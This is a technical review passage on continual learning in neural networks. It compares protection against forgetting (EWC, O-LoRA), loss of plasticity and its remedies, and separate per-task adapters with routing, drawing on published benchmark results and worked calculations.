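On the sequence of 11 image datasets with CLIP, the method's final score was 89.0 percent with both additions and removals, 87.3 with additions only, 86.6 with removals only and 85.6 with neither. The method freezes the experts and router of each finished task, so forgetting can come only from choosing the wrong router. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from better learning. The 89.0 percent is also slightly above the 88.3 percent that Yu and colleagues reported for separate adapters on these datasets.

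MoE-Adapters, the earlier system by Yu and colleagues, finished at 85.0 percent, but its shortfall does not look like a gradual loss of plasticity. The largest gap was on the first task, aircraft models, where it ended at 49.8 percent, compared with 62.0 for full fine-tuning on that dataset alone. Its aircraft accuracy averaged 50.2 percent over the whole sequence, so it was already far behind after the first task, when no earlier training could have interfered. On the last task, it was only 1.8 points behind.

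In *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed architecture limits how well a model can adapt to new tasks. Their method, D-MoLE, measures each layer's gradients on about 1 percent of the new task's data and adds new experts to the layers with the largest gradients. It freezes the old experts and continues to use the most relevant ones. After nine tasks, its average score was 82.2, compared with 86.0 for a separate adapter on each task and 50 to 57 for three mixtures that share their experts.

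D-MoLE outperformed the shared mixtures because it retained earlier tasks better. Its published averages let us calculate the scores for the first, eighth and ninth tasks just after training on each.

| Score just after training | Captions (1st) | Knowledge questions (8th) | Medical questions (9th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | 151.4 | 49.5 | 49.9 |
| One shared adapter, no protection | 151.9 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
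| Dense mixture, all experts active | 152.3 | 50.9 | 48.4 |
| Sparse mixture, few experts active | 154.8 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| MoLA, more experts in later layers | 149.3 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| EWC-LoRA | 151.9 | 49.4 | 46.0 |
| O-LoRA | 151.9 | 48.7 | 44.8 |
| D-MoLE | 148.2 | 47.8 | 48.4 |

The caption score measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. On the last two tasks, D-MoLE scored 1.5 to 1.7 points below separate adapters and no better overall than the mixtures that reused their experts. Adding new experts prevented overwriting here but did not improve the model's ability to learn.

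### Does sharing by itself harm new learning?

The evidence that sharing parameters alone reduces plasticity is weak, and weaker than the evidence against strong protection of earlier tasks. In the experiments of Ge and colleagues, the three shared mixtures rely on routing alone to limit forgetting, and all the continual methods had the same limit on trainable parameters. On the eighth task, every shared mixture slightly outperformed the separate adapter. On the ninth, they trailed it by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.3 points. With 2,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so only the 3.3-point gap is large relative to the sampling error. The two methods with added protection, EWC-LoRA and O-LoRA, did worse on the ninth task, trailing the separate adapter by about 4 and 5 points respectively.

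Sharing a router seems to harm retention of earlier tasks far more than learning of new ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced CoRe-MoE's separate routers with one router for all tasks, the final average score fell from 71.2 to 54.6. The reported forgetting implies an average of about 70.7 just after training on each task, so the model still learned the tasks almost as well as it did with separate routers.

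Joint training gives the clearest sign that sharing an adapter can lower scores. Ge and colleagues also trained one adapter on all nine tasks at once, without protection or a sequence. It scored 87.9 percent on questions about diagrams and 44.9 on the medical questions, compared with 96.8 and 49.9 for separate adapters. Those tasks may have been competing for the adapter's limited capacity, or the joint run may have needed more training. On some other tasks, such as the captions in the table, the joint adapter did as well as the separate one.

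## Long training runs: plasticity lost without any protection

When a continual learner does worse than a model trained from scratch in a short sequence of tasks, the obvious explanation is whatever method protects the old tasks. In a long sequence, loss of trainability is another possible cause, and it produces the same kind of gap.

### Two thousand pairs of images

Dohare and colleagues built their sequence of two-class ImageNet tasks to isolate loss of plasticity. For each task, a small convolutional network trains for 250 passes over 1,200 images and is then tested on 200 others. It starts the next task with the same weights, except for the output weights, which the researchers reset to zero so that those learned on earlier tasks can't interfere. The pairs of classes are random, so later tasks are no harder than earlier ones.

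Accuracy, averaged over 30 runs, fell from 89 to 77 percent, but the pattern of decline depended on the step size. With the largest of the three step sizes shown, the network did best on the first two tasks and eventually did worse than a linear classifier. With smaller steps, accuracy rose at first and then fell to just above that of the linear classifier, so a study that stopped after a few tasks might have reported an improvement.

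No fresh deep network was trained on each task for comparison, although early accuracy is a reasonable substitute when difficulty stays constant. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) made the direct comparison on CIFAR-100. An 18-layer network started with five classes and received five more at a time until it had all 100. At every stage it trained for 200 epochs on the data of all classes so far, so forgetting was not a factor. A second network started from random weights at every stage and trained on the same data. The incremental network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes. Its final accuracy was 5 percent lower, even though it had trained for 4,000 epochs in total and the network started at the last stage had trained for 200.

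Some changes to training slowed or stopped the decline. On the ImageNet pairs, L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero, kept accuracy rising over 5,000 tasks. Shrink and Perturb, which also adds a little random noise to the weights, worked well too. The best results came from continual backpropagation, the researchers' own method. It scores each hidden unit by a running average of

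|output of the unit| × sum of |its outgoing weights|

and now and then gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights. The unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network currently computes. In the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, this happened about once every 200 updates, and it removed the loss of plasticity entirely.

Dropout, normalisation and the Adam optimiser, all standard tools, increased the loss of plasticity on a sequence of 800 digit-classification tasks with shuffled pixels. L2 regularisation and Shrink and Perturb helped on these tasks only within a narrow range of settings.

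Later work hasn't reproduced the whole ranking. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) ran their own versions of both image problems in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. L2 regularisation failed on the ImageNet pairs and continual backpropagation failed on the growing set of CIFAR-100 classes, though Dohare and colleagues had reported that each method worked on that problem. Loss of plasticity appeared again in both, so that finding looks more robust than the success of any one method for preventing it.

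### Eight languages in a cycle

These image networks are tiny and their tasks are artificial. In June 2026, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same decline in language models trained on ordinary text. They trained the models for up to 48 cycles, each using new text, with 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. After each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and discarded it, so the original never trained on Vietnamese. They scored each copy by the area under its validation-loss curve, which is smaller when the loss falls sooner. They reset the optimiser at every task, so any decline had to come from the weights.

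More training helped most of the models at first. The area shrank by about 0.5 percent for the model with 53 million parameters and by more than 1.5 percent for the one with 314 million, presumably because they had learned something useful for Vietnamese from the other languages. The trend then reversed in every model, immediately after the first cycle in the two smallest and after the seventh in the model with 83 million parameters.

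To find the turning points more precisely, the researchers added probes within cycles and smoothed the results. They then fitted the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins and P is the number of parameters outside the embedding table, which stores a vector for each token. Doubling P multiplies T by about 1.77.

| Parameters, millions | Observed onset, in tasks | Onset from the formula |
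|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 138 |

For a model of one billion parameters, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That fits an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues (2025) that models of this size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. For seven billion parameters, the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens.

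I would not lean on these extrapolations.

The power law's estimates rest on eight points, all from models far smaller than those in current use, and a straight line fits the points almost as well (R² of 0.891 against 0.897). At one billion parameters, the line gives 372 tasks, nearly the same as the power law, so agreement with Springer and colleagues doesn't favour either fit. At seven billion, the line gives about 12.6 trillion tokens and the power law 9 trillion. The power law predicted left-out points better, but its exponent has a standard error of 0.10, which with so few points gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.58 to 1.08. Larger models bring diminishing returns only if the exponent is below 1, and the interval includes values above 1.

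The onset is the point where further training starts to do more harm than good to the learning of Vietnamese. A model just past the onset may still learn Vietnamese faster than an untrained model. It may also have lost some trainability well before the onset, with transfer masking the loss.

Models can lose plasticity even without abrupt changes of task. When the researchers trained their 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on a single fixed mixture of all eight languages, all three eventually declined. The 27-million-parameter model fell back to its first score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages were cycled. This doesn't show that mixing slows the decline, because the first scores were measured at different points, after 5 billion tokens in one run and 40 billion in the other. Dohare and colleagues had seen a similar decline with a simulated walking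 robot. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the floor's friction was held constant.

Plasticity loss may be slight or absent over a short series of fine-tuning tasks. Dohare and colleagues say it may not occur at all when there are few tasks. Zheng and colleagues' adapter experiments also suggest this, since plain LoRA learned almost as well as separate models.

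### How a trained network becomes a bad starting point

Each task starts with the weights left by the previous one. Random initial weights have properties that make learning easy, and training gradually removes those properties.

One of these properties is that most units respond to at least some inputs. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If training shifts a unit's weights so far that its input is negative for every example, its output and the gradient for its incoming weights are always zero, so ordinary training can't change those weights. Such a unit is called dead. In the shuffled-digit experiment of Dohare and colleagues, up to 25 percent of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

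Weights also tend to grow, which makes each update smaller relative to the weight. Adam limits each update to roughly the step size, so with a step of 0.001 a weight of 0.1 can change by about 1 percent per update, but a weight of 10 by only 0.01 percent. *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* (Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) found that the largest singular value of each weight matrix grew during training while the smallest stayed about the same. Singular values measure how much the matrix stretches inputs along different directions. As the gap between them widens, gradients from different examples point in increasingly similar directions, which leaves the network fewer ways to change.

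They give a small example of how a perfect solution to one task can hold up the next. A network with two inputs computes

f(x) = θ₂ · ReLU(θ₁x), with θ₁ = [1, 0; 0, a] and θ₂ = (0, a)

The old task has a target output of 0 for the input (1, 0), and the network outputs exactly 0 for any a. The new task has a target output of 1 for the input (0, 1), where the network currently outputs a². The gradient for each of the two weights equal to a has size a(1 − a²), so it is close to zero when a is small. Ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1 bring the output to 0.72 if a starts at 0.5, but only to 0.0007 if a starts at 0.01.

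Prakash and colleagues generalise this to many directions. In a simplified network whose response to weight changes stays fixed during training, the error splits into independent components. After K steps with learning rate η, the share of a component that remains is

(1 − ηλ)^K

where λ measures how strongly changes in the weights can move the outputs in that direction. In the small example λ is 2a², which is 0.5 for a = 0.5 and 0.0002 for a = 0.01. With η = 0.01 and K = 1,000, less than 1 percent of the error remains in the first case and 99.8 percent in the second. If a new task's error lies mostly in directions with a tiny λ, the network can't learn the task in the time available.

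The λ values are closely tied to the curvature of the loss, which Prakash and colleagues measured at the start of each new task. In an unprotected network on the ImageNet pairs, the loss was still curved in many directions at task 50 but in only a few by task 300. They call this spectral collapse. Tasks that began with less curvature ended with lower accuracy.

That is a correlation, and their remedy doesn't quite establish causation. The remedy, L2 regularisation combined with a reward for varied features, preserved plasticity on all four problems they tried. The reward follows most directly from the theory, but it failed on all four when used alone. L2 regularisation affects curvature but also keeps weights small, so the combination's success could have more than one explanation.

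The cause is even less clear in language models, where neither the share of inactive units nor the average size of the weights explains the loss of plasticity by itself. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found more than 95 percent of the units nearly inactive in one layer of their 53-million-parameter model. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of such units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles after plasticity had begun to decline.

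Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, identified a more specific candidate cause in the readout, the final matrix w that turns a language model's features into a score for each token. During training, the error g in those scores passes back through the same matrix, and ‖wᵀg‖² measures how much of it reaches the rest of the model. Over long training, this transmission weakened as the ability to learn declined. Restoring the readout brought back part of the lost plasticity, and the benefit was larger where transmission had weakened more. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause, but since the recovery was partial, other weights probably matter too.

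### Penalties that keep a network able to learn

If initial weights are good for learning, a simple remedy is to pull the network back towards them. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, call this L2 Init. The method minimises

L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ holds the weights from before the first task. A weight that matters to the current task stays where that task needs it. A weight that no longer affects the loss drifts back to its initial value, ready for later use. L2 regularisation also frees such weights, but it pulls them towards zero, which can leave units with almost no signal passing through them.

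On five sequences of image tasks, L2 Init was always among the three best methods for average accuracy during training. L2 regularisation did well on two of the sequences and lost much more plasticity on the other three. It seems to matter that L2 Init pulls the weights towards their own initial values. When the researchers instead pulled them towards a newly drawn random set at every step, performance was poor on all three sequences they tried. The researchers used small networks, with hidden layers of 100 units, and did not study forgetting.

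Spectral regularisation targets a property of the initial weights and leaves their exact values free. For each weight matrix W, Lewandowski and colleagues add the penalty

(σ₁(W)² − 1)²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value, along with a similar penalty that keeps the bias terms small. This stops any direction from growing out of proportion, and the weights can otherwise move far from where they began. It was consistently among the best methods on image tasks with both a residual network and a vision transformer, and its results depended less on the penalty strength than those of other regularisers.

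Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, extend the penalty to every singular value:

‖WᵀW − I‖² = Σ_i (σ_i² − 1)²

The penalty is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so that W neither stretches nor shrinks its inputs. (If W has more columns than rows, the condition applies to its rows instead.) In the small example above, θ₁ has singular values of 1 and a. The spectral penalty has no effect on a, which is small, whereas this penalty pushes it up towards 1.

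The penalty can also revive dead units. A dead unit gets no gradient from the task, but the penalty acts directly on its weights. When active units change, the penalty rotates the dead unit's weights to keep them roughly perpendicular to the others, which may bring the unit's input above zero again. Rosseau and colleagues observed such revivals. Their methods matched or beat the alternatives on sequences of up to 1,000 image tasks and added a few percent to training time. They ran only a small preliminary test on transformers, so it is not yet known whether the penalty would help a large language model.

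### Similar names, different jobs

These methods are easy to confuse with the ones that protect old tasks, since both groups include quadratic penalties and orthogonality constraints.

| Method | What it favours | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Weights close to those that solved old tasks | Remembering old tasks |
| L2 Init | Weights close to those before any task | Learning new tasks |
| O-LoRA | A new update perpendicular to old updates | Remembering old tasks |
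| Dynamical isometry | Perpendicular directions within one weight matrix | Learning new tasks |

EWC and L2 Init differ most in how they treat a weight that matters for an old task but not for the current one. EWC holds it at the old solution, while L2 Init lets it drift back towards its initial value, which may speed up forgetting. In the earlier calculation with a single weight, separate EWC penalties from k old tasks gave the new task a share of 1/(1 + kλ) in determining that weight, which shrinks as tasks accumulate. L2 Init has only one anchor, so with a penalty of the same form the new task's share stays at 1/(1 + λ) however many tasks came before. A large λ would still hinder learning, but the effect would not grow with the number of tasks.

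Similarly, requiring orthogonality between tasks leaves fewer directions available as the sequence goes on, whereas requiring it within a layer does not, because the layer can rotate from one near-orthogonal matrix to another as often as training requires. However, the within-layer constraint doesn't prevent the new matrix from overwriting what the network learned on earlier tasks.

General claims about "regularisation" or "orthogonality" can therefore mislead. Evidence that L2 Init preserves plasticity does not support EWC, and evidence that O-LoRA impairs learning does not count against near-orthogonal layers.

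### A control that separates the two losses

To find out how much of a gap comes from protection, an experiment needs three learners on the same new task: the protected learner, an unprotected learner that has been through the same sequence, and a fresh model. If their accuracies just after training are p, u and s, the gap splits into two parts:

s − p = (s − u) + (u − p)

The difference s − u is the effect of earlier training without protection, and u − p is the additional effect of protection. Three experiments from earlier sections either included all three learners or measured scores against a fresh learner, and their results differ widely.

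| Experiment | Loss from earlier training, s − u | Added loss from protection, u − p | Total, s − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC-LoRA on DomainNet, % of separate accuracy | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| EWC on 20 robot tasks, forward transfer | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| ClonEx on the hard robot sequence, success rate | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Protection accounts for about two thirds of the gap on DomainNet and almost none of it on the hard robot sequence. On the 20 robot tasks, it accounts for more than the whole gap, since earlier training helped there.

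Protection complicates this split because it also changes the weights a learner starts the new task with, and sometimes improves them, as KeepLoRA seems to do. A fourth run, on a copy of the protected learner with the protection switched off, shows whether the active restriction or the inherited weights impair learning.

Even then, a positive s − u need not mean a loss of trainability, since an unsuitable previous task can have the same effect. Repeating the comparison at different points in training helps to distinguish the two, because an unsuitable task does its damage whenever it comes just before the new one, while a loss of trainability should grow with the length of training. The Vietnamese probe can be used for this by training copies of the learner on the same unseen task after 2, 10, 50 and 200 others, then discarding the copies. All the learners should get a new output head, a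 reset optimiser and the same training budget. A second, longer budget would show whether a learner that falls behind is only slower or levels off at a lower performance.

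## When lost learning outweighs reduced forgetting

A method that protects old tasks usually reduces forgetting but lowers immediate accuracy. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the alternative, which may be a single unprotected model or a separate model for each task.

### The accounting

As before, let LA be the mean immediate accuracy over T tasks. Let F be the mean forgetting, the average drop from immediate to final accuracy on the earlier tasks. F equals backward transfer (BWT) with its sign reversed.

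The final accuracy on an earlier task is its immediate accuracy minus whatever the model has since forgotten. The last task has no later training to suffer from. The final accuracies therefore add up to T · LA − (T−1) · F, and dividing by T gives the average:

A_T = LA − ((T−1)/T) · F

One point of mean forgetting costs half a point of final accuracy with two tasks and 0.9 points with ten.

Now compare a protected learner, p, with an unprotected one, u, trained on the same sequence. The protected learner finishes ahead only if

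((T−1)/T) · (F_u − F_p) > LA_u − LA_p

The left side is the forgetting that protection prevents, and the right side is the learning it gives up. If the learner hardly forgets without protection, the left side is close to zero and almost any loss of learning outweighs it, unless protection also makes performance on old tasks improve later.

Separate models are harder to beat because they don't forget at all. Let S be their mean accuracy and R the accuracy they lose when the system picks the wrong one. The protected learner wins only if

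LA_p − ((T−1)/T) · F_p > S − R

If the system can always identify the task, R is zero. A protected learner that forgets nothing then outperforms the separate models only if it learned the tasks better, on average, than they did.

### Ten invented tasks

Suppose separate models reach 90 percent on each of ten tasks. An unprotected learner also reaches 90 percent on each task but then forgets 40 points on average. A protected learner forgets only 5 points, but it reaches two points less on each successive task, falling from 90 percent on the first to 72 percent on the tenth.

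| Percent | Unprotected | Protected | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy just after training | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| Mean forgetting | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Final average | 54 | 76.5 | 90 |

Protection prevents 0.9 × 35 = 31.5 points of forgetting but reduces learning by 9 points, so the protected learner beats the unprotected one by 22.5 points. It still trails the separate models by 13.5 points, and eliminating its remaining forgetting would recover only 4.5 of these. The protected learner would come out ahead only if the separate models lost more than 13.5 points through wrong choices.

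In this example, protection becomes less attractive as the sequence gets longer. If the loss of learning keeps growing by two points with each new task, its mean after T tasks is T − 1 points, while the mean reduction in forgetting can never exceed 35 points. The two are equal at 35 tasks, and beyond that even the unprotected learner has the higher average. Real losses may level off, but if they keep growing, they can eventually exceed the reduction in forgetting, which is limited.

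The average also weights all tasks equally, even if people use some more than others. In the example, the protected learner ends with 77 percent accuracy on the nine older tasks and 72 percent on the newest, while the unprotected one ends with 50 and 90 percent. If the newest task receives more than 60 percent of the requests, the unprotected learner gives more correct answers.

The outcome can vary across published results. *Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on T5-large, using 15 text-classification tasks in two orders. It measures forgetting as the drop from each task's highest score, so adding average forgetting to average final accuracy gives mean peak accuracy. This may be higher than the mean accuracy measured immediately after training on each task.

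| Percent | Mean peak accuracy | Forgetting × 14/15 | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, sequential LoRA | 76.7 | 27.8 | 48.9 |
| One order, EWC | 66.5 | 18.8 | 47.7 |
| Another order, sequential LoRA | 72.4 | 42.0 | 30.5 |
| Another order, EWC | 81.3 | 29.1 | 52.2 |

In the first task order, EWC forgot 9 points less but its peak scores were 10 points lower, so it finished slightly behind. In the second, it reached higher peaks and forgot less, finishing 22 points ahead. The penalty may not be the only difference, because the study groups EWC with the methods that don't use LoRA.

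### A case with almost no forgetting to save

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Their main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of five simulated tasks. In the first set, the robot always moves a black bowl onto a plate, and only the bowl's starting place changes. In the second, it puts different groceries into a basket. The third has longer chores, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. The model learned through reinforcement learning, by attempting the tasks and receiving a reward when it succeeded.

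One method in the comparison uses a separate LoRA adapter for each task, switched on only for that task. In the table, "new" is the success rate just after training, calculated with the formula above from the final success rate and the forgetting score.

| Success in percent | Bowl, new | Bowl, final | Groceries, new | Groceries, final | Chores, new | Chores, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
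| Plain sequential LoRA | 81.4 | 81.2 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 87.9 | 89.8 |
| EWC | 66.7 | 66.1 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 87.2 | 86.6 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.7 | 80.2 | 92.4 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| SLCA, slower learning in most of the model | 69.4 | 69.9 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| RETAIN, keeps half of each update | 68.3 | 66.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 87.5 | 86.2 |
| Separate adapter for each task | 79.6 | 79.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
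| Joint training on all five tasks | – | 85.8 | – | 95.7 | – | 90.5 |

On the bowl tasks, plain sequential training lost 0.2 points to forgetting, so EWC had almost no forgetting to prevent, but EWC reduced immediate success by 15 points. On the chores, sequential training improved performance on the old tasks, and EWC removed that benefit as well.

The size of EWC's deficit depends on its tuning. With a penalty of zero, EWC is plain sequential training, so a much weaker penalty would have closed most of the gap, but Hu and colleagues searched only within a factor of ten of published settings. SLCA and RETAIN make smaller updates, so they may fall short partly because they learn slowly, which extra training would fix.

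Sequential training also finished 0.8 to 1.6 points ahead of the separate adapters. With three random seeds, these leads are too small to establish a difference, but the single adapter at least matched the five separate ones. It scored 3 to 6 points higher on tasks outside the sequence. Separate adapters don't help with a task that has no adapter of its own, unless the system uses one from a related task.

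These results come from favourable conditions. The tasks within each set are alike, the instruction names the task, and Hu and colleagues chose tasks on which the model already had some success. The model also kept its earlier skills under plain sequential training on 30 tasks drawn from all three sets, but Hu and colleagues did not compare this with training separate adapters for those 30 tasks. In Continual World, by contrast, small robot-control networks trained from random weights forgot almost everything when they had no protection against forgetting.

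Forgetting depended heavily on the training method. When the same model learned the bowl tasks by imitating demonstrations, it scored about 93 percent just after training (higher than with reinforcement learning) but 30 percent at the end. Perfect protection against forgetting could have saved up to 63 points, enough to justify a large loss of learning. Imitation can push the model towards actions it would hardly ever take, whereas reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of actions the model already tries, which keeps it closer to its starting behaviour.

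Hu and colleagues conclude that the low forgetting requires reinforcement learning, a large pretrained model and LoRA together. The evidence for needing the large pretrained model and LoRA is weaker, because the runs that tested them had trouble learning at all. A small network with 12 million parameters started at 67 percent success and averaged about 22 percent just after training. The large model went from 57 to about 40 percent when all its weights were trained. That run also kept the learning rate chosen for LoRA, which may have been too high for full training.

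They also measured how strongly updates for a new task interfere with pretrained skills. If g is the gradient for the new task and f_d is the Fisher importance of weight d for the pretraining tasks, the measure is

E = Σ_d f_d g_d² / Σ_d g_d²

The score averaged 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one, which fits the idea that a large model has more spare directions. But f_d was scaled by its largest value in each network, so a few extreme weights could also explain the large model's low score.

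### The price of separate adapters

Storage is the most visible drawback, though often a small one. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues report that an ordinary adapter has 2.36 million parameters on T5-large and 6.55 million on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. At two bytes per parameter, a thousand adapters for the larger model would take about 13 gigabytes, half as much as the model.

Their own adapters are far smaller. The method factorises each pretrained weight matrix W once, keeps the r strongest components as fixed matrices U, Σ and V, and trains only an r by r matrix R for each task:

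ΔW = U Σ R Vᵀ

With r = 32, each task needs an adapter of 147,000 parameters on T5-large and 82,000 on the larger Llama 2. The router can take up more storage than the adapters, because it includes a shared matrix with a row and a column for every dimension of the word embeddings. For the larger Llama 2, that matrix holds 26 million numbers, as many as 320 adapters.

Isolated adapters also do not benefit from related tasks. In the robot experiments, joint training beat separate adapters by 2 to 6 points. Fisch and colleagues measured how earlier tasks affect learning speed by training T5 on two tasks and then a third. When both earlier tasks were helpful, starting from the latest model closed 42.7 percent of the gap between a fresh start and perfect performance from the first step. When both were harmful, learning was 24.7 percent worse than from a fresh start.

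These figures are medians over 16 sequences of each type, again built from task pairs with strong effects, so they don't show how much earlier tasks would matter in an ordinary sequence.

### Finding the right adapter

If users or software state which task they want, the system can choose the adapter directly. Otherwise, a router has to infer the task from the input. *Beyond Routing Saturation* shows that short benchmarks make this look too easy. On the UCIT benchmark, the SAME method matched inputs to the right expert 99.8 percent of the time because each task's instructions have distinctive wording.

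The study therefore built FLEX, a sequence of 34 tasks for LLaVA. Many tasks share a format, including 20 sets of short-answer questions, and the researchers standardised the wording around the questions. Their baseline, PureLoRA, trains an independent adapter for each task. Its router compares an input's image and text features with each task's averages and mixes the adapters according to similarity.

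| Way of choosing among the same 34 adapters | Right adapter ranked first, % | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| PureLoRA's normal mixture | 83.8 | 54.6 |
| Only the top-ranked adapter | 83.8 | 54.3 |
| Mixture with more weight on the top ranks | 83.8 | 56.3 |
| RanPAC, a better task classifier | 87.7 | 56.1 |
| True task identity | 100 | 60.0 |

PureLoRA loses 5.4 points when it has to infer the task, and the better routers reduce this loss, R, to just under 4 points. To beat separate adapters on these tasks, a shared model that needs no router would have to keep its combined losses from poor learning and forgetting below R.

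SAME, which uses a fixed pool of shared experts with the same total rank, did not achieve this. It scored 50.2 with its own router and 54.2 with RanPAC. It reached only 58.2 even when given the true task identity, so imperfect routing was not its only problem.

The harm from choosing the wrong adapter depends on the tasks. When PureLoRA was forced to use the wrong adapter on six pairs of tasks it often confused, its score fell on five. It dropped by 45 points when one set of ImageNet classes received the adapter for another set. On the sixth pair, the score on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, rose by 2 points with the adapter for a similar dataset. Confusing tasks with similar inputs does little harm if they also need similar answers.

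Lou and colleagues tested routing over longer sequences of image-classification tasks. Their method chooses experts separately in each layer, using two of the stored routers, each of which activates three experts. In the last layer, the correct task's expert was among the active ones for 96.7 percent of images after 10 tasks, 90.2 percent after 100 and 85.8 percent after 301. The share fell further in the third layer, from 83.5 to 58.4 percent, but this may do less harm because early layers detect edges and textures that many tasks share.

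That is a slow decline for a thirtyfold increase in tasks. The study doesn't report accuracy with perfect routing, so we don't know how much the missed experts reduce final accuracy. The router's design clearly affects final accuracy. With 100 tasks, it fell from 68.3 to 44.0 percent when one growing router replaced the separate routers, and to 58.3 percent when the task was identified once for the whole network instead of in each layer.

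Storage is a larger concern here. After 100 tasks, the method had added 91 million parameters, slightly more than the original image model contains. The experts' total size grows linearly with the number of tasks, which is how Lou and colleagues describe the growth overall. But the routers' total size grows with the square of the number of tasks, because each new router has an output for every expert so far. For a model with 12 layers and a width of 768, the routers would need about 47 million weights after 100 tasks and 419 million after 301.

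*CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) uses a router that needs no training. It averages the unmodified model's features over a batch of prompts and picks the adapter with the most similar stored average. If no stored average is close enough, it creates a new adapter or, once the pool is full, overwrites the least-used one. With eight adapters for the eight TRACE tasks, each task got its own adapter and the model forgot essentially nothing.

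The published task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, average 0.41 for this system, 0.26 for EWC, 0.18 for sequential LoRA and 0.11 for O-LoRA. O-LoRA forgot about half as much as sequential LoRA but still scored lower, so it must have learned the tasks much less well. However, its settings came from earlier work on other models and may not have suited this one. The untuned model scored 0.31, which is higher than it scored after training with EWC, sequential LoRA or O-LoRA.

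Routing is also easier in CaLLM than in FLEX. CaLLM makes one routing choice for a whole batch of prompts from the same task, so one unusual prompt has little effect. A deployed assistant often has to make that choice based on a single question.

### What tips the balance

Sharing is more useful when tasks are similar. When Celik and colleagues reduced the pool from eight adapters to six, two arithmetic tasks shared one and the model forgot little. With four, a single adapter handled question answering, stance detection and arithmetic, and the change in performance on old tasks fell to −0.19, almost as bad as the −0.21 with one adapter for all tasks. Similarity can make routing harder, but the GQA example suggests that confusing two truly similar tasks may not matter. The difficulty arises when similar inputs need different answers.

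Protecting an old task matters less if the task returns with new training data, because the model can relearn it, and not at all if nobody will use it again. Celik and colleagues also mixed the eight tasks in a stream of 500 small chunks, so that each task returned many times. In this stream, four adapters did best, at 0.42, compared with 0.39 for eight and 0.38 for six. They suggest that alternating between related tasks works like replay. Each adapter in the smaller pool also received more data, which may explain part of the gain. They ran each pool size only once, so the differences could be due to chance.

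Data per task matters for the same reason. Ramesh and Chaudhari's Isolated learner fell further behind joint training when each class had fewer images. In the robot experiments, sharing helped partly by making learning faster. Doubling the training on the weakest task allowed sequential training to match joint training in the three settings where the gap had been largest.

Longer task sequences hurt both approaches. New tasks become harder for a protected model to learn as penalties accumulate and free space shrinks, while routing becomes less accurate as separate adapters become harder to tell apart. On the available evidence, routing seems to decline more gradually than the protected model's ability to learn, but no study here measures both on the same few hundred tasks.

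The case for protection is weaker when a large pretrained model can learn with small updates, as in the robot study. Size alone is not enough, since CaLLM's sequential baseline used supervised training on a language model with 12 billion parameters and forgot heavily. It is therefore worth measuring how much the unprotected model forgets under the intended training method before adding protection.

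The comparison with separate models often depends on whether task identity is known. If it is, reduced forgetting gives the protected learner no advantage, and it can outperform separate models only by learning the tasks better. O-LoRA did not do so on the T5 text benchmarks.

### Where each approach does best

The case for protection against forgetting is strongest when a single model must handle a moderate number of related tasks, with little data for each, no access to old data and no reliable way to identify the task, and when training without protection would cause a lot of forgetting. Protection can then greatly reduce forgetting, whereas separate adapters would miss useful transfer between tasks and some inputs would be routed to the wrong adapter.

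Results for TreeLoRA, which organises adapters by the similarity of their tasks' gradients, give some indication of how much sharing can improve learning. In Celik and colleagues' experiments, it averaged 0.60 on the two arithmetic tasks, compared with 0.28 for CaLLM's isolated adapters. It did much worse on code, but its eight published task scores average 0.43, slightly above CaLLM's 0.41, although the paper gives TreeLoRA's average as 0.39. The isolated adapter for one of the arithmetic tasks scored only 0.15, so part of the arithmetic gap may be because that adapter was poorly trained.

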